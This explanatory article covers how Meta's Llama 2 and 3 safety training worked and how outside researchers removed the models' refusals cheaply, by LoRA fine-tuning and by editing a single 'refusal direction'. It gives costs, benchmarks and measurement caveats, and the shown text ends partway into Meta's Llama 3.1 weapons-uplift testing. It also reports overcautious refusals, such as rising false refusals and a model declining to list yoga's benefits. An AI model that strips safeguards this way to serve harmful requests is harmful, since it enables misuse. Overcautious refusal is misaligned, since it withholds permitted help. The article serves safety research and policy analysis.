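# Removing the safety training from Meta's Llama models: what outside researchers showed, and what Meta's risk assessments tested

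## Open weights, safety training and the release of Llama 2 in July 2023

Llama is a family of large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, made by Meta, the company that owns Facebook. On 18 July 2023 Meta released the second generation, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use, and let people download its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Meta trained the chat versions to refuse many harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and between October 2023 and July 2024 outside researchers showed that they could remove the refusals for under $200 and then for under $3. Meta has published accounts of how it tested its models for risk. How well those tests measure the risk of a downloaded copy depends on which version of the model Meta tested.

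### What a person gets with the weights

Running a language model is mostly multiplication and addition. The program turns text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly everything specific to Llama 2 is in the weights, including its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain questions about chemistry. Meta also supplied sample code for screening inputs and outputs, but developers can leave it out.

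*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper that Meta published with the models, describes four sizes, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion weights. Meta released all but the 34-billion model, which it held back because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. Red-teaming means having people deliberately attack a model to find out where it gives bad answers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. With a hosted model, the user sends text to a company's computers and gets text back, so the company can screen messages, close accounts or quickly replace the model with a corrected version. The company has no such control over people who have the weights on their own machines. They can run the model without filters, change the weights and give copies to others.

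Llama 2 was available both in the cloud and as a local copy from launch. In its launch announcement, Meta (2023) pointed developers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to the content-filtering tools there, and added that the model also ran locally on Windows. A local copy does not include the Azure filters. On the same day, Microsoft (2023) told developers that they could fine-tune language models (train them further) on their own PCs.

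A company also cannot easily recall copies. In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama only to selected researchers and organisations. It leaked, and Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, according to a brief press item, OpenUK's *Meta and Microsoft Unveil the Next Generation of ‘Llama’* (2023). Meta distributed copies of Llama 2 itself, under a licence and an acceptable use policy that forbid certain uses. These legal terms have no effect on what the file will do on somebody's computer.

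### From base model to chat model

Meta first trained Llama 2 to predict the next token, or fragment of text, using about 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. This stage, called pretraining, took 1.7 million graphics-processor hours for the largest model. It produced a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it or write more questions like it. At this stage, Meta had not trained the model to follow instructions or refuse requests.

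Meta left some sites with a lot of personal information out of the pretraining text but chose not to filter out toxic material. Touvron and colleagues explain that a model trained on hate speech is more useful for detecting it, and that they found models trained on less aggressively filtered text needed fewer examples in later safety training. As a result, they say, the base models should be deployed only after significant safety tuning.

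To turn the base model into Llama 2-Chat, Meta had annotators write 27,540 example conversations, each a prompt with a good answer, and trained the model to imitate them. Meta then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared pairs of answers and picked the better one more than 1.4 million times. Meta used these choices to train reward models, which take a prompt and an answer and return a score, and then trained the chat model to produce answers that score highly. It built separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because an answer can be very helpful but unsafe, such as detailed instructions for making a bomb.

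### The safety training of Llama 2-Chat

Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests. In Llama 2-Chat it had three components, which used the same methods as the rest of the fine-tuning.

Meta began Llama 2's safety training with supervised examples. Annotators worked from a list of risk categories (crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, unqualified medical or legal advice) and a list of ways to trick a model, such as role play or false premises. They wrote prompts that they expected to draw bad answers, then wrote the answers the model should give. After a few thousand examples, the model's own safe answers were more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta stopped collecting examples and moved to reinforcement learning.

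For that second part annotators again wrote hostile prompts, but now they only had to choose the safest of the model's answers. The core of the reward model's training is one formula. For a chosen answer and a rejected one, the training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the score, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. The chat model's training then uses the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score is below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test set, the 0.15 cut-off caught 55% of the unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers scoring below it were unsafe.

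During the last round of reinforcement learning, Meta also subtracted a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift away from those of the model it started from. Touvron and colleagues wanted to keep training stable and to prevent the model from finding odd answers that the reward model scores highly but people do not. The procedure scores what the model writes and keeps it near its starting point, but no term in it measures whether the model has lost any knowledge.

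In the third part, context distillation, Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a hostile prompt and collected the more careful answers that followed. It then trained the model to give those answers without the sentence, so that the caution came from the weights instead of the instructions. Applying this to all prompts made the model vague and too quick to refuse, so Meta used it only on hostile prompts, and only when the safety reward model scored the new answer above the old one.

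### What Meta tested before release

More than 350 people took part in the red-teaming, including Meta employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud. They typed prompts and recorded the responses, and Meta used the results in further training. Over several rounds, successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Touvron and colleagues do not list changing the weights among the attack methods.

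The red team also specifically tested whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues write only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". They give no tasks or scores, and they do not specify whether the testers used a base model, an early chat model or the finished one. The paper therefore does not show whether the models had little knowledge of weapons or had been trained to withhold it, and "mitigated" could describe a change in either their knowledge or their refusals.

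Meta tested Llama 2-Chat and rival models on roughly 2,000 hostile prompts, made up of 1,351 single questions and 623 longer conversations. Three raters scored each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or a 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was about the same as or lower than those of its rivals, including ChatGPT. Touvron and colleagues warn that the content standards used for the ratings probably favour their model.

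The published safety results for the base models come from automatic benchmarks, which Meta also ran on the chat versions. TruthfulQA measures how often a model's answers are both true and informative, and ToxiGen measures how often it writes toxic sentences in text about minority groups.

| Llama 2 size | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, chat | ToxiGen, base | ToxiGen, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
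| 7 billion | 33.29% | 57.04% | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| 13 billion | 41.86% | 62.18% | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| 70 billion | 50.18% | 64.14% | 24.60% | 0.01% |

The drop in toxicity is very large, and it came from fine-tuning alone, because each pair of models shares the same pretraining. The chat models' scores measure how they respond to these prompts as released. These models were built from pretrained models that wrote toxic text about a fifth to a quarter of the time on the same benchmark, and the table cannot show how much of that tendency would return if someone fine-tuned them further.

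Meta concluded that an open release, "when done safely", would be a net benefit to society. Its announcement also called the open approach safer, because many outside developers would test the models, find faults and help fix them. This argument has some merit, since much of what the public knows about Llama's weaknesses comes from outsiders who had the weights. But a fix requires releasing new weights, and anyone who has the old ones can keep using them. Touvron and colleagues also conceded that their testing, which was all in English, "has not — and could not — cover all scenarios".

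Meta also published the base weights the same day, in the same three sizes. In its announcement, it mentioned red-teaming only for the fine-tuned models. Touvron and colleagues advise users of the base models, which had no refusal training to remove, to be particularly cautious and to take extra steps in tuning and deployment.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Meta's safety training was fine-tuning, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model again with different examples and a different aim. They don't have to repeat the pretraining that Meta paid for. Meta counts this saving for other companies among the benefits of an open release.

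Cost used to be an obstacle to retraining large models. To train all of a model's weights, a computer has to store each weight along with several other numbers used to adjust it. For a model with 70 billion weights, this takes far more memory than a home computer has. *LoRA* (2021), which has accompanying code from Microsoft, proposed a way around this called low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added numbers, called the adapter.

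Most of a model's weights sit in large square or rectangular tables, or matrices. Take one with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. It holds 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers, about 67 million, and ordinary fine-tuning may alter every one of them. An adapter replaces that freedom with two thin matrices, A and B:

new matrix = W₀ + B × A

W₀ is the original matrix, which stays frozen. A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Multiplying B by A gives an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix of corrections to W₀. These can change every entry, but only in patterns that 16 directions can express, and 16 is called the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable values as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, which here is 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144, or 0.39% of the number in the full matrix. The rank of 16 is a textbook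 value used to illustrate the calculation and does not come from a study of Llama.

For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports that its method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Memory use fell by a factor of only 3, because the frozen weights must stay in memory while the adapter trains. On the paper's language tasks, the method matched or beat full fine-tuning. Three years later, *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) described exponential growth in the literature on the method.

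*DAgent* (2025) explains that the owner of a trained adapter can merge it permanently into the original weights or keep it as a separate plug-in. A separate adapter leaves the original file unchanged and is a small fraction of the model's size, so someone can share an altered Llama by sending only the adapter to anyone who has already downloaded the model.

Companies train adapters for legitimate purposes, such as making a model better at summarising contracts. A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other behaviour, so anything that makes fine-tuning cheaper for these companies also makes it cheaper for someone who wants to remove the refusals.

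### What a model can do and what it declines to do

A model's capability is how well it does the tasks it attempts, such as writing code that runs or describing a procedure correctly. Refusal is when it declines a request, and testers usually measure this as a refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model declines. Capability and refusal can vary separately, and Touvron and colleagues print examples of this with little comment.

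"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" shows how an early version and the final version of the chat model responded to a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. The early version wrote a competent email in which the sender claimed to have been robbed abroad and promised to repay the money. The final version declined and briefly lectured the user on honesty. It probably could still write such an email, since it continued to write ordinary letters well.

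A model can also answer readily but incorrectly, as happened in an experiment on the amount of safety data. Meta trained six variants with between none and all of its roughly 100,000 safety samples. One test question asked what "sex in a pan", which is a dessert, tastes like. The variant with no safety data answered that it was a spicy and sour Thai dish with fish, meat or seafood. The variant with all the safety data treated the question as sexual and warned against such activities with a pan. A tester who checked only whether the model answered would have concluded that the last variant was less capable than the first, although neither described the dessert correctly.

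That experiment is also the closest Meta came in the Llama 2 paper to examining a model without its refusals. Meta used the variants to study how much safety data was enough. Reward models scored how safe and how helpful the answers looked, and the average helpfulness score held steady as the safety data increased. On a set of 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, false refusals rose from 15% to 27%. The experiment did not measure dangerous capability, because a reward model's score does not show whether an answer about a pathogen or a piece of malicious code would work in practice.

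Touvron and colleagues conflate refusing to help with being less able to help when they discuss bioterrorism and cybercrime. They write that they tuned the models to avoid these topics and to "diminish any capabilities they might have offered for those use cases". The difference hardly matters for people using a hosted service, who don't get the help if the model refuses, unless they find a clever prompt. It matters a great deal for people with the weights, because they can train the refusal away and use whatever the model knew, which may be a lot or nothing useful. So when a tester asks a released chat model for dangerous help and gets little, the result may not apply to a model that someone else makes by retraining it.

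## October 2023 to July 2024: removing refusals for under $200, then under $3

In October 2023, about three months after Meta released Llama 2, researchers published four papers showing that a little more training removes most of the refusals from its chat versions. None of the papers reported spending more than $200 on a Llama model. In July 2024, a follow-up paper showed that the same could be done to Llama 3, Meta's next generation, for under $3.

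### Four papers on Llama 2-Chat

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) trained low-rank adapters for all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat that Meta had released, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights (7B, 13B and 70B). They used a single graphics processor (GPU) and spent less than $200 per model to rent it and produce the training examples. The 70B model matters most because it was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it.

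They gave the models harmful requests before and after the change and counted the refusals. AdvBench, an existing benchmark, supplied 520 of these requests. Lermen and colleagues found it repetitive (24 of the 520 are variations on how to build a bomb), so they wrote another benchmark, RefusalBench, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4. Its core is 783 requests in seven categories, including hate, harassment, hacking and misinformation.

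The original 70B model refused 744 of the 783 RefusalBench requests (95%), and the altered one refused 5 (0.6%). On AdvBench, the original models refused almost everything, while the altered 70B model refused 5 of 520 requests (about 1%). Lermen and colleagues also tried 103 requests about copyrighted text, a subject missing from their training examples. The altered model refused 1.9% of all 886 requests, so the drop in refusals extended to that subject too.

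The researchers also ran two tests of general performance, since a model that stops refusing is little use if it loses its abilities. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the 70B model's score went from 0.62 to 0.63. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking how a short passage continues, it went from 0.82 to 0.83. These differences are too small to mean much, and neither test showed a loss of ability.

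In a separate project, the same three researchers and Pranav Gade altered the 13B model. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 99.03% to 2.11%. Given three tries at each request, the altered model answered every request at least once. The researchers put the cost at under $200, assuming $1.50 per GPU-hour. At the same price, the computing that Meta used to pretrain the 13B model would have cost about $553,000, more than 2,700 times as much.

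Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, needed only 100 examples and one GPU-hour. They altered eight chat models from five organisations, including Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13B, but their hardware could not handle the 70B model. They tested the models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, subjects they had kept out of the training examples. Before the change, the two Llama models gave no harmful answers. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to 98.5% and 99.5% of the questions. The other six models started with harmful answers to between 8% and 25.5% of the questions and all ended between 98% and 99.5%, so Llama's stricter safety training made no visible difference to the result.

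Meta had used roughly 100,000 safety samples, a thousand times as many as Yang and colleagues used. After training on only 50 examples, the 13B model answered 93% of the questions. Yang and colleagues trained only in English, but the 13B model also gave harmful answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each. They also ran ToxiGen, the toxicity benchmark on which Meta had reported 0.00% for the 13B chat model. By their own scoring, the model's toxicity rose about thirtyfold, so they must have scored the original slightly above zero.

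Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested models with 30 requests in each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and they reported the share that got a 5. Training Llama 2-Chat 7B on ten harmful examples, which took five updates to the weights, raised that share from 0.3% to 50.0%. Training on 50 or 100 examples raised it to about 80%.

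The cost of less than $0.20 in the same paper's abstract is for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune through its own service. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing so that it could tighten the service, but Meta had no way to change the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

### Harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals

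Qi and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could weaken safety training by accident. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on three public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, using the settings Meta recommended to developers. The share of worst-scoring answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with one collection, from 0.6% to 12.1% with another, and from 0% to 18.8% with a third, which taught the model to discuss images.

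Those shares are far below the 80% from deliberate training, and most harmful requests still did not get a fully harmful answer. But Meta encouraged companies to fine-tune Llama 2 for their own products, and a company doing so could weaken the refusals without noticing. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes but did not settle which is right: the model may partly lose its safety training when it is trained on something else, or training it to be helpful may make it less cautious. The loss was uneven, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the more affected categories.

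The researchers tested one remedy, on GPT-3.5 Turbo only, by mixing examples of refusals into the new training data. Training on one of the harmless datasets had raised the share of answers with the worst score from 5.5% to 31.8%, and adding refusals brought it down to about 20%. A careful company could include these examples, but someone trying to remove the refusals would leave them out.

A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, presented these findings to lawmakers in January 2024. It says ten harmful examples were enough to make Llama 2-Chat respond to "most harmful prompts". The paper's figure was exactly half, so the brief's wording is slightly stronger, although answers with a harm score of 3 or 4 may also count as responses.

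Safety scores for a released chat model therefore apply only to the exact weights that were tested. They stop being reliable once someone trains the model further, even for an innocent purpose, and a developer would have to test it again to know how often it still refuses harmful requests.

### From GPU-hours to minutes

In June 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which described a way to disable refusals without training the model. The method edits the weights directly, needs no examples of harmful answers, and costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights.

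On 1 July 2024, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reported the times and costs of removing refusals from Llama 3, which Meta had released in April. Volkov works at Palisade Research, the AI safety organisation behind much of the 2023 work, and first submitted the paper as a four-week project for a course on AI alignment.

Removing the refusals with standard fine-tuning methods on one rented GPU took 5 minutes for Llama 3 8B and 45 minutes for Llama 3 70B. Volkov put the costs at under $0.50 and under $2.50. Doing the same to the 8B model on a free cloud service took 30 minutes. Volkov gives times of one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B with newer methods, including the weight edit by Arditi and colleagues.

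The result is an adapter file of less than 100 megabytes, under a thousandth the size of Llama 3 70B, which takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Only the person who makes the adapter needs the skill and the $2.50, and anyone else can add the file to their own copy of the model.

| Study | Model | GPU time | Cost | File to share | Measured or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13B | 1 GPU-hour | no dollar figure | no figure | time reported from their runs |
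| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | at most 133 GPU-hours | under $200 | no figure | cost calculated at an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour; the time limit follows from that price |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B and 70B | no total | under $200 per model | adapter, no size given | reported upper limit on spending |
| Arditi and colleagues | a 70B model | no figure | under $5 | no figure | reported upper limit |
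| Volkov, standard methods | Llama 3 8B | 5 minutes | under $0.50 | under 100 MB | time measured; cost estimated from cloud prices |
| Volkov, free cloud service | Llama 3 8B | 30 minutes | $0 | under 100 MB | time measured |
| Volkov, standard methods | Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes | under $2.50 | under 100 MB | time measured; cost estimated from cloud prices |
| Volkov, newer methods | Llama 3 8B | 1 minute | no figure | under 100 MB | partly estimated |
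| Volkov, newer methods | Llama 3 70B | 30 minutes | no figure | under 100 MB | partly estimated |

The cost fell from $200 to $2.50, but the two figures cover different things. Lermen and colleagues included the cost of producing their examples, while Volkov reused private sets of examples from the earlier projects and counted only the cost of the GPU. Most of the saving came from software that trains the same kind of adapter in far less time. Cheaper hardware does not explain it, because $2.50 for 45 minutes is $3.33 an hour, more than double the rate that Gade and colleagues assumed.

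Some of Volkov's broader claims are less well supported than the times for the standard methods. Volkov says that newer methods cut the computing time by a factor of 3 to 5. That fits the 8B model, which went from five minutes to one, but the 70B model went from 45 minutes to 30, a factor of only 1.5. Volkov also says that the computing needed fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is extrapolated from the time another group needed to fine-tune a smaller model, and the 2023 figure comes from a private communication. Volkov predicts a further fall, by a factor of 2 to 10, in 2025. That would make little practical difference, since almost anyone who wants an altered model can already afford $2.50.

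### Why such a small change is enough

Five updates to the weights could undo much of the safety training that Meta had spent months on. Qi and colleagues conclude that methods like Meta's make only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. That fits Meta's reinforcement learning, which penalised Llama 2-Chat for drifting far from its starting point. The safety training may have changed the model's behaviour only slightly, which would explain why so few updates could undo it.

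Arditi and colleagues looked for that change inside the models. While a language model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, which its layers update in turn. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They compared the points for harmful and harmless requests and found, in each of the 13 chat models they examined, a single direction that separates the two and controls whether the model refuses. The models included Llama 2-Chat at 7B, 13B and 70B and Llama 3 at 8B and 70B.

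When the researchers erased the direction from the models' internal numbers, the models mostly stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions. One model declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These results are better evidence than a correlation because changing the direction changed the models' behaviour in both cases.

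It also explains why the model keeps its other abilities. If refusal depends mainly on one direction out of thousands, removing that direction can leave nearly everything else unchanged. After the edit, Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, down from 91.2%. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 61.8% to 59.5%, and the other models' scores on that benchmark fell too. Arditi and colleagues think this may be because TruthfulQA includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, where an answer can resemble a refusal.

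In a simpler experiment, Lermen and colleagues supplied the opening words of a willing answer along with each AdvBench request, and the unaltered Llama 2-Chat models then refused only 35% to 55% of the time. Each new token depends on those before it, so an answer that has started to comply tends to go on complying. Much of the safety training seems to act on the first few words. If so, further training only has to change how answers start, and the model can complete them using knowledge from pretraining.

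Later research suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to those for refusals where the model lacks an ability. Pushing a model along any of the directions had much the same effect, but erasing one left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. In one, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. In the other, Zhao and colleagues separated the internal signal that a request is harmful from the one that produces a refusal, and found that the first can remain when the second is gone.

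Arditi and colleagues had called their work an existence proof and written that the direction might stand for something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The later findings don't make refusals any harder to remove, but they suggest that a model without its refusals can still represent a request as dangerous and answer it anyway.

### How the researchers judged refusals

The simplest way to count refusals is to search each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". Lermen and colleagues did this on both benchmarks, and Gade and colleagues did it on AdvBench. The method misses refusals in unusual wording. Yang and colleagues also noticed that a model sometimes called a request illegal and then answered it, which a phrase search could count as a refusal.

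Two versions of the same paper show how much the counting method matters. In the October 2023 version, Lermen and colleagues reported that the original 70B model had a refusal rate of 78.9% on RefusalBench (618 of 783). In the May 2024 version, they reported 95%. A longer list of refusal phrases could account for the difference, since refusals that match no phrase on the list count as compliance. The altered model's refusal rate barely changed, from 0.5% to 0.6%. For that model, they also had a person read every answer, and they added any refusals that the phrase search had missed. The drop in refusals was therefore at least 78 percentage points and probably about 94.

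Gade and colleagues judged the RefusalBench answers more carefully. They hired three contractors to rate the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one, and settled the 3% of cases where the contractors disagreed. The original model refused almost every request. The altered one followed 99.5% of instructions in most categories and about 90% in hate speech. Gade and colleagues also tested another developer's published uncensored derivative of Llama 2 13B, which followed 60% to 80% of instructions. This is the best evidence from 2023 that the refusals were gone, because it does not depend on a list of phrases.

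Yang and colleagues filtered the answers by rule, then checked the rest by hand. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score the answers and counted only those with the worst score, which may be one reason why they report about 80% for the 7B model while Yang and colleagues report 98.5%. The questions and the training also differed, so these percentages don't show which method works better. Volkov found 11 ways of measuring the success of such attacks in the literature.

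Test conditions can matter even more than the judge. A chat model usually runs with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message. Llama 2's default system prompt contained explicit safety rules. Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models with and without that prompt, using 159 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests.

| Edited model | Harmful requests answered, default system prompt | Harmful requests answered, no system prompt |
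|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

A tester who left the default prompt in place would conclude that the edit had barely affected the 70B model. Anyone running the weights themselves can delete the prompt, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for open weights. Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, showed no such gap between the columns, and Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt did not fully explain the gap in Llama 2. Even without the prompt, the edited 70B model complied with fewer than two-thirds of the requests, so on Llama 2 this edit appears to have been less thorough than the fine-tuning by Lermen and colleagues.

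### Whether the answers were correct or useful

Of the October 2023 papers, *BadLlama* went furthest in checking whether the altered model's answers were helpful, as well as whether it agreed to answer. Gade and colleagues had one person rate each answer as completely unhelpful, moderately helpful or very helpful, partly to catch answers that dodged the request without refusing it. On average, their altered model scored between moderately and very helpful, while the original was completely unhelpful. The altered model also beat the published uncensored derivative in every category.

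That rating is still one person's impression. It shows that the answers addressed the request and looked useful, but someone without training in microbiology cannot tell whether a plausible laboratory procedure would work. The harm ratings by Yang and colleagues have the same limit. Two annotators judged 76% of the altered 13B model's answers extremely harmful and 18% very harmful, but a frightening answer could be rated extremely harmful even if it contained a crucial mistake.

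The main score in *Badllama 3* counts attempts to answer, and Volkov warns that a model could get a high score by writing gibberish. A response to a request for malware counts as a success even if the code does not compile. On that score, Llama 3 70B went from 7% to 96% on requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and from 39% to 100% on cybercrime. Volkov thought the answers looked reasonable "to the naked eye" and planned to measure their quality in a later version.

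One category in those results does depend on accuracy, because HarmBench counts a request for copyrighted text as successful only if the model reproduces the text. After standard fine-tuning, the 70B model's score in this category went from 33% to 32%, and the 8B model's fell from 27% to 17%. Volkov notes that all known methods do poorly in this category and that the score depends on the model's size and abilities. The results illustrate that removing a refusal does not give a model knowledge it lacks, though the comparison with other harmful requests is limited because reciting a book from memory is not much like explaining how to attack a network.

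The general benchmarks are indirect evidence of usefulness, because a model that answers exam questions as well as it did before being altered has probably kept its other knowledge too. Yang and colleagues found that the average score over six benchmarks went from 47.2 to 47.3 for the 7B model and from 55.8 to 55.1 for the 13B. Gade and colleagues found slightly lower scores on most of eight benchmarks.

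Volkov reports minimal loss of performance, but the results are a little less reassuring than that. After standard fine-tuning, the 8B model's score on a short version of the GSM8K maths test fell from 76% to 68%, and the 70B model's fell from 92% to 87%. The other scores moved less, and several rose. These shortened tests use few questions, so some of the change may be noise.

These results show that people with the weights can recover roughly whatever knowledge the chat model had, but not that Llama 2 or Llama 3 knew anything that would have helped someone build a weapon. The researchers mostly accept this. In the 2024 version of their paper, Lermen and colleagues say the scope of misuse from current models is limited and that their concern is with future ones. Gade and colleagues write that nobody knows the full extent of the harm Llama 2 could cause, and they expected its worst uses to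 be deception, harassment and disinformation.

Gade and colleagues' results might also understate what a determined person could get from the model. They trained it to stop refusing but did not try to make it better at anything harmful. They expected that fine-tuning a model for a task such as deception would make it considerably better at that task. Someone with a specific purpose could therefore train the model further, and tests done before that training would not measure what it could add.

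### What the authors withheld, and what they asked for

Lermen and colleagues withheld the altered weights, the training examples and the exact method to prevent people from misusing their model or copying their work. They thought that publishing the idea, the cost and the results would be enough to make their point. Gade and colleagues withheld the same things. As a result, outsiders cannot rerun these experiments exactly or check whether the training examples overlap with the test questions. Lermen and colleagues offered to share RefusalBench on request. In 2024, Lermen and Rogers-Smith presented the paper as a talk at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

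Independent work makes up for much of what was withheld. Yang et al. described their method, and Qi et al. and Arditi et al. published their code. These groups used different examples, tests and judges, and all found that refusals could be removed, so a flaw in one unpublished data set cannot explain the overall result. The exact percentages from the withheld models are harder to verify.

Some of the researchers were also arguing for a position on open release. In *unRLHF*, a blog post of 12 October 2023, Gade, Ladish and Lermen presented cheap removal of refusals as a case against releasing model weights at all. Yang and colleagues reported nearly the same finding but support open release. They asked for better protection, such as filtering harmful text out of the training data or building models that break when someone trains them for harm. Arditi and colleagues thought that their method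 did not substantially change the risk of open release, since people already knew that fine-tuning could remove refusals. These researchers disagree about open weights but reported the same technical result, which is a good reason to believe it.

Lermen and colleagues pointed out that Meta's Llama 2 paper describes the model's safety training and red-teaming at length but does not discuss someone fine-tuning the safety training away. They argued that developers should make the risks of fine-tuning a core part of any risk assessment before releasing weights, because they cannot take the weights back if a model later turns out to be dangerous. Gade and colleagues asked for assessments that cover a broad range of fine-tuning, including training that makes a model better at a harmful task as well as training that stops it from refusing.

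## July 2024: what Meta tested before it released Llama 3.1

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, with models of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and published three accounts of how it had tested them. It reported that it had not found the models making people much better at attacking computer networks or planning chemical and biological attacks. Three weeks earlier, Volkov had reported removing the refusals from the previous Llama 3 models for under $3, so it matters whether the models Meta tested could still refuse. The models in the phishing test had no safety training, and Meta did not state which version it used in the chemical and biological study.

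### The version used in each test

The main technical paper is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the cybersecurity tests in more detail. Meta also described its testing in a blog post, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024). Both papers mostly call the Llama 3.1 models "Llama 3".

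| Test | Version of the model, in Meta's words | Could refusals have lowered the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a chemical or biological attack | "Llama 3 models" | Possibly; Meta does not state the version |
| Phishing | "helpful-only versions of Llama 3" | Unlikely |
| Helping people to hack | "an unmoderated Llama 3 405b model" | Unclear |
| Hacking without human help | "unmoderated Llama 3 405b" | Unclear, but the main failures were failed attempts |
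| Exploiting flaws in small programs | "Llama 3 instruction tuned models" | Yes, in principle |

A helpful-only model follows instructions but has no training to refuse harmful ones. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a later project that also tested Llama 3 models, uses the term in the same sense. Wan and colleagues used such models "to avoid confounding model capabilities with the efficacy of safety tuning". A refusal would have hidden how well the model could deceive someone, which is what they wanted to measure.

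Wan and colleagues do not define "unmoderated". It could mean a helpful-only model, or the ordinary chat model without a separate program filtering its inputs and outputs. They call such filters "guardrails" and present both hacking results under the heading "Assessed risk without guardrail mitigations", which fits the second meaning. But their reason for using helpful-only models in the phishing test applies just as well to hacking, so the first meaning is plausible too.

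Meta also released the base version of the 405B model, according to the abstract of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. None of the descriptions of these five tests identifies that version as the one tested. Wan and colleagues write that their results "measure a base model with and without guardrails applied", but by "base" they seem to mean a model without extra tools or filters, since they also use the word for Llama models that refuse requests. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the commentator thezvi liked having access to the base model, reasoning that safety protocols would not stay in place on open weights anyway.

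Much of Meta's other safety testing measured the models' refusals. The Llama Team wrote more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability and counted how often the model broke Meta's content rules. It also counted refusals of harmless requests. Its red team "focused on prompt-level attacks", such as role play and conversations that escalate gradually, because it considered these closer to real-world use. In its list of limitations, the Llama Team warns that people may find new ways to jailbreak the models, or trick them into answering with a clever prompt. It does not mention there that people could remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

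### The chemical and biological weapons study

Meta gave teams of two people six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. All the teams could use the internet, and all except the control teams also had Llama 3 models that could run code and search the web and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success.

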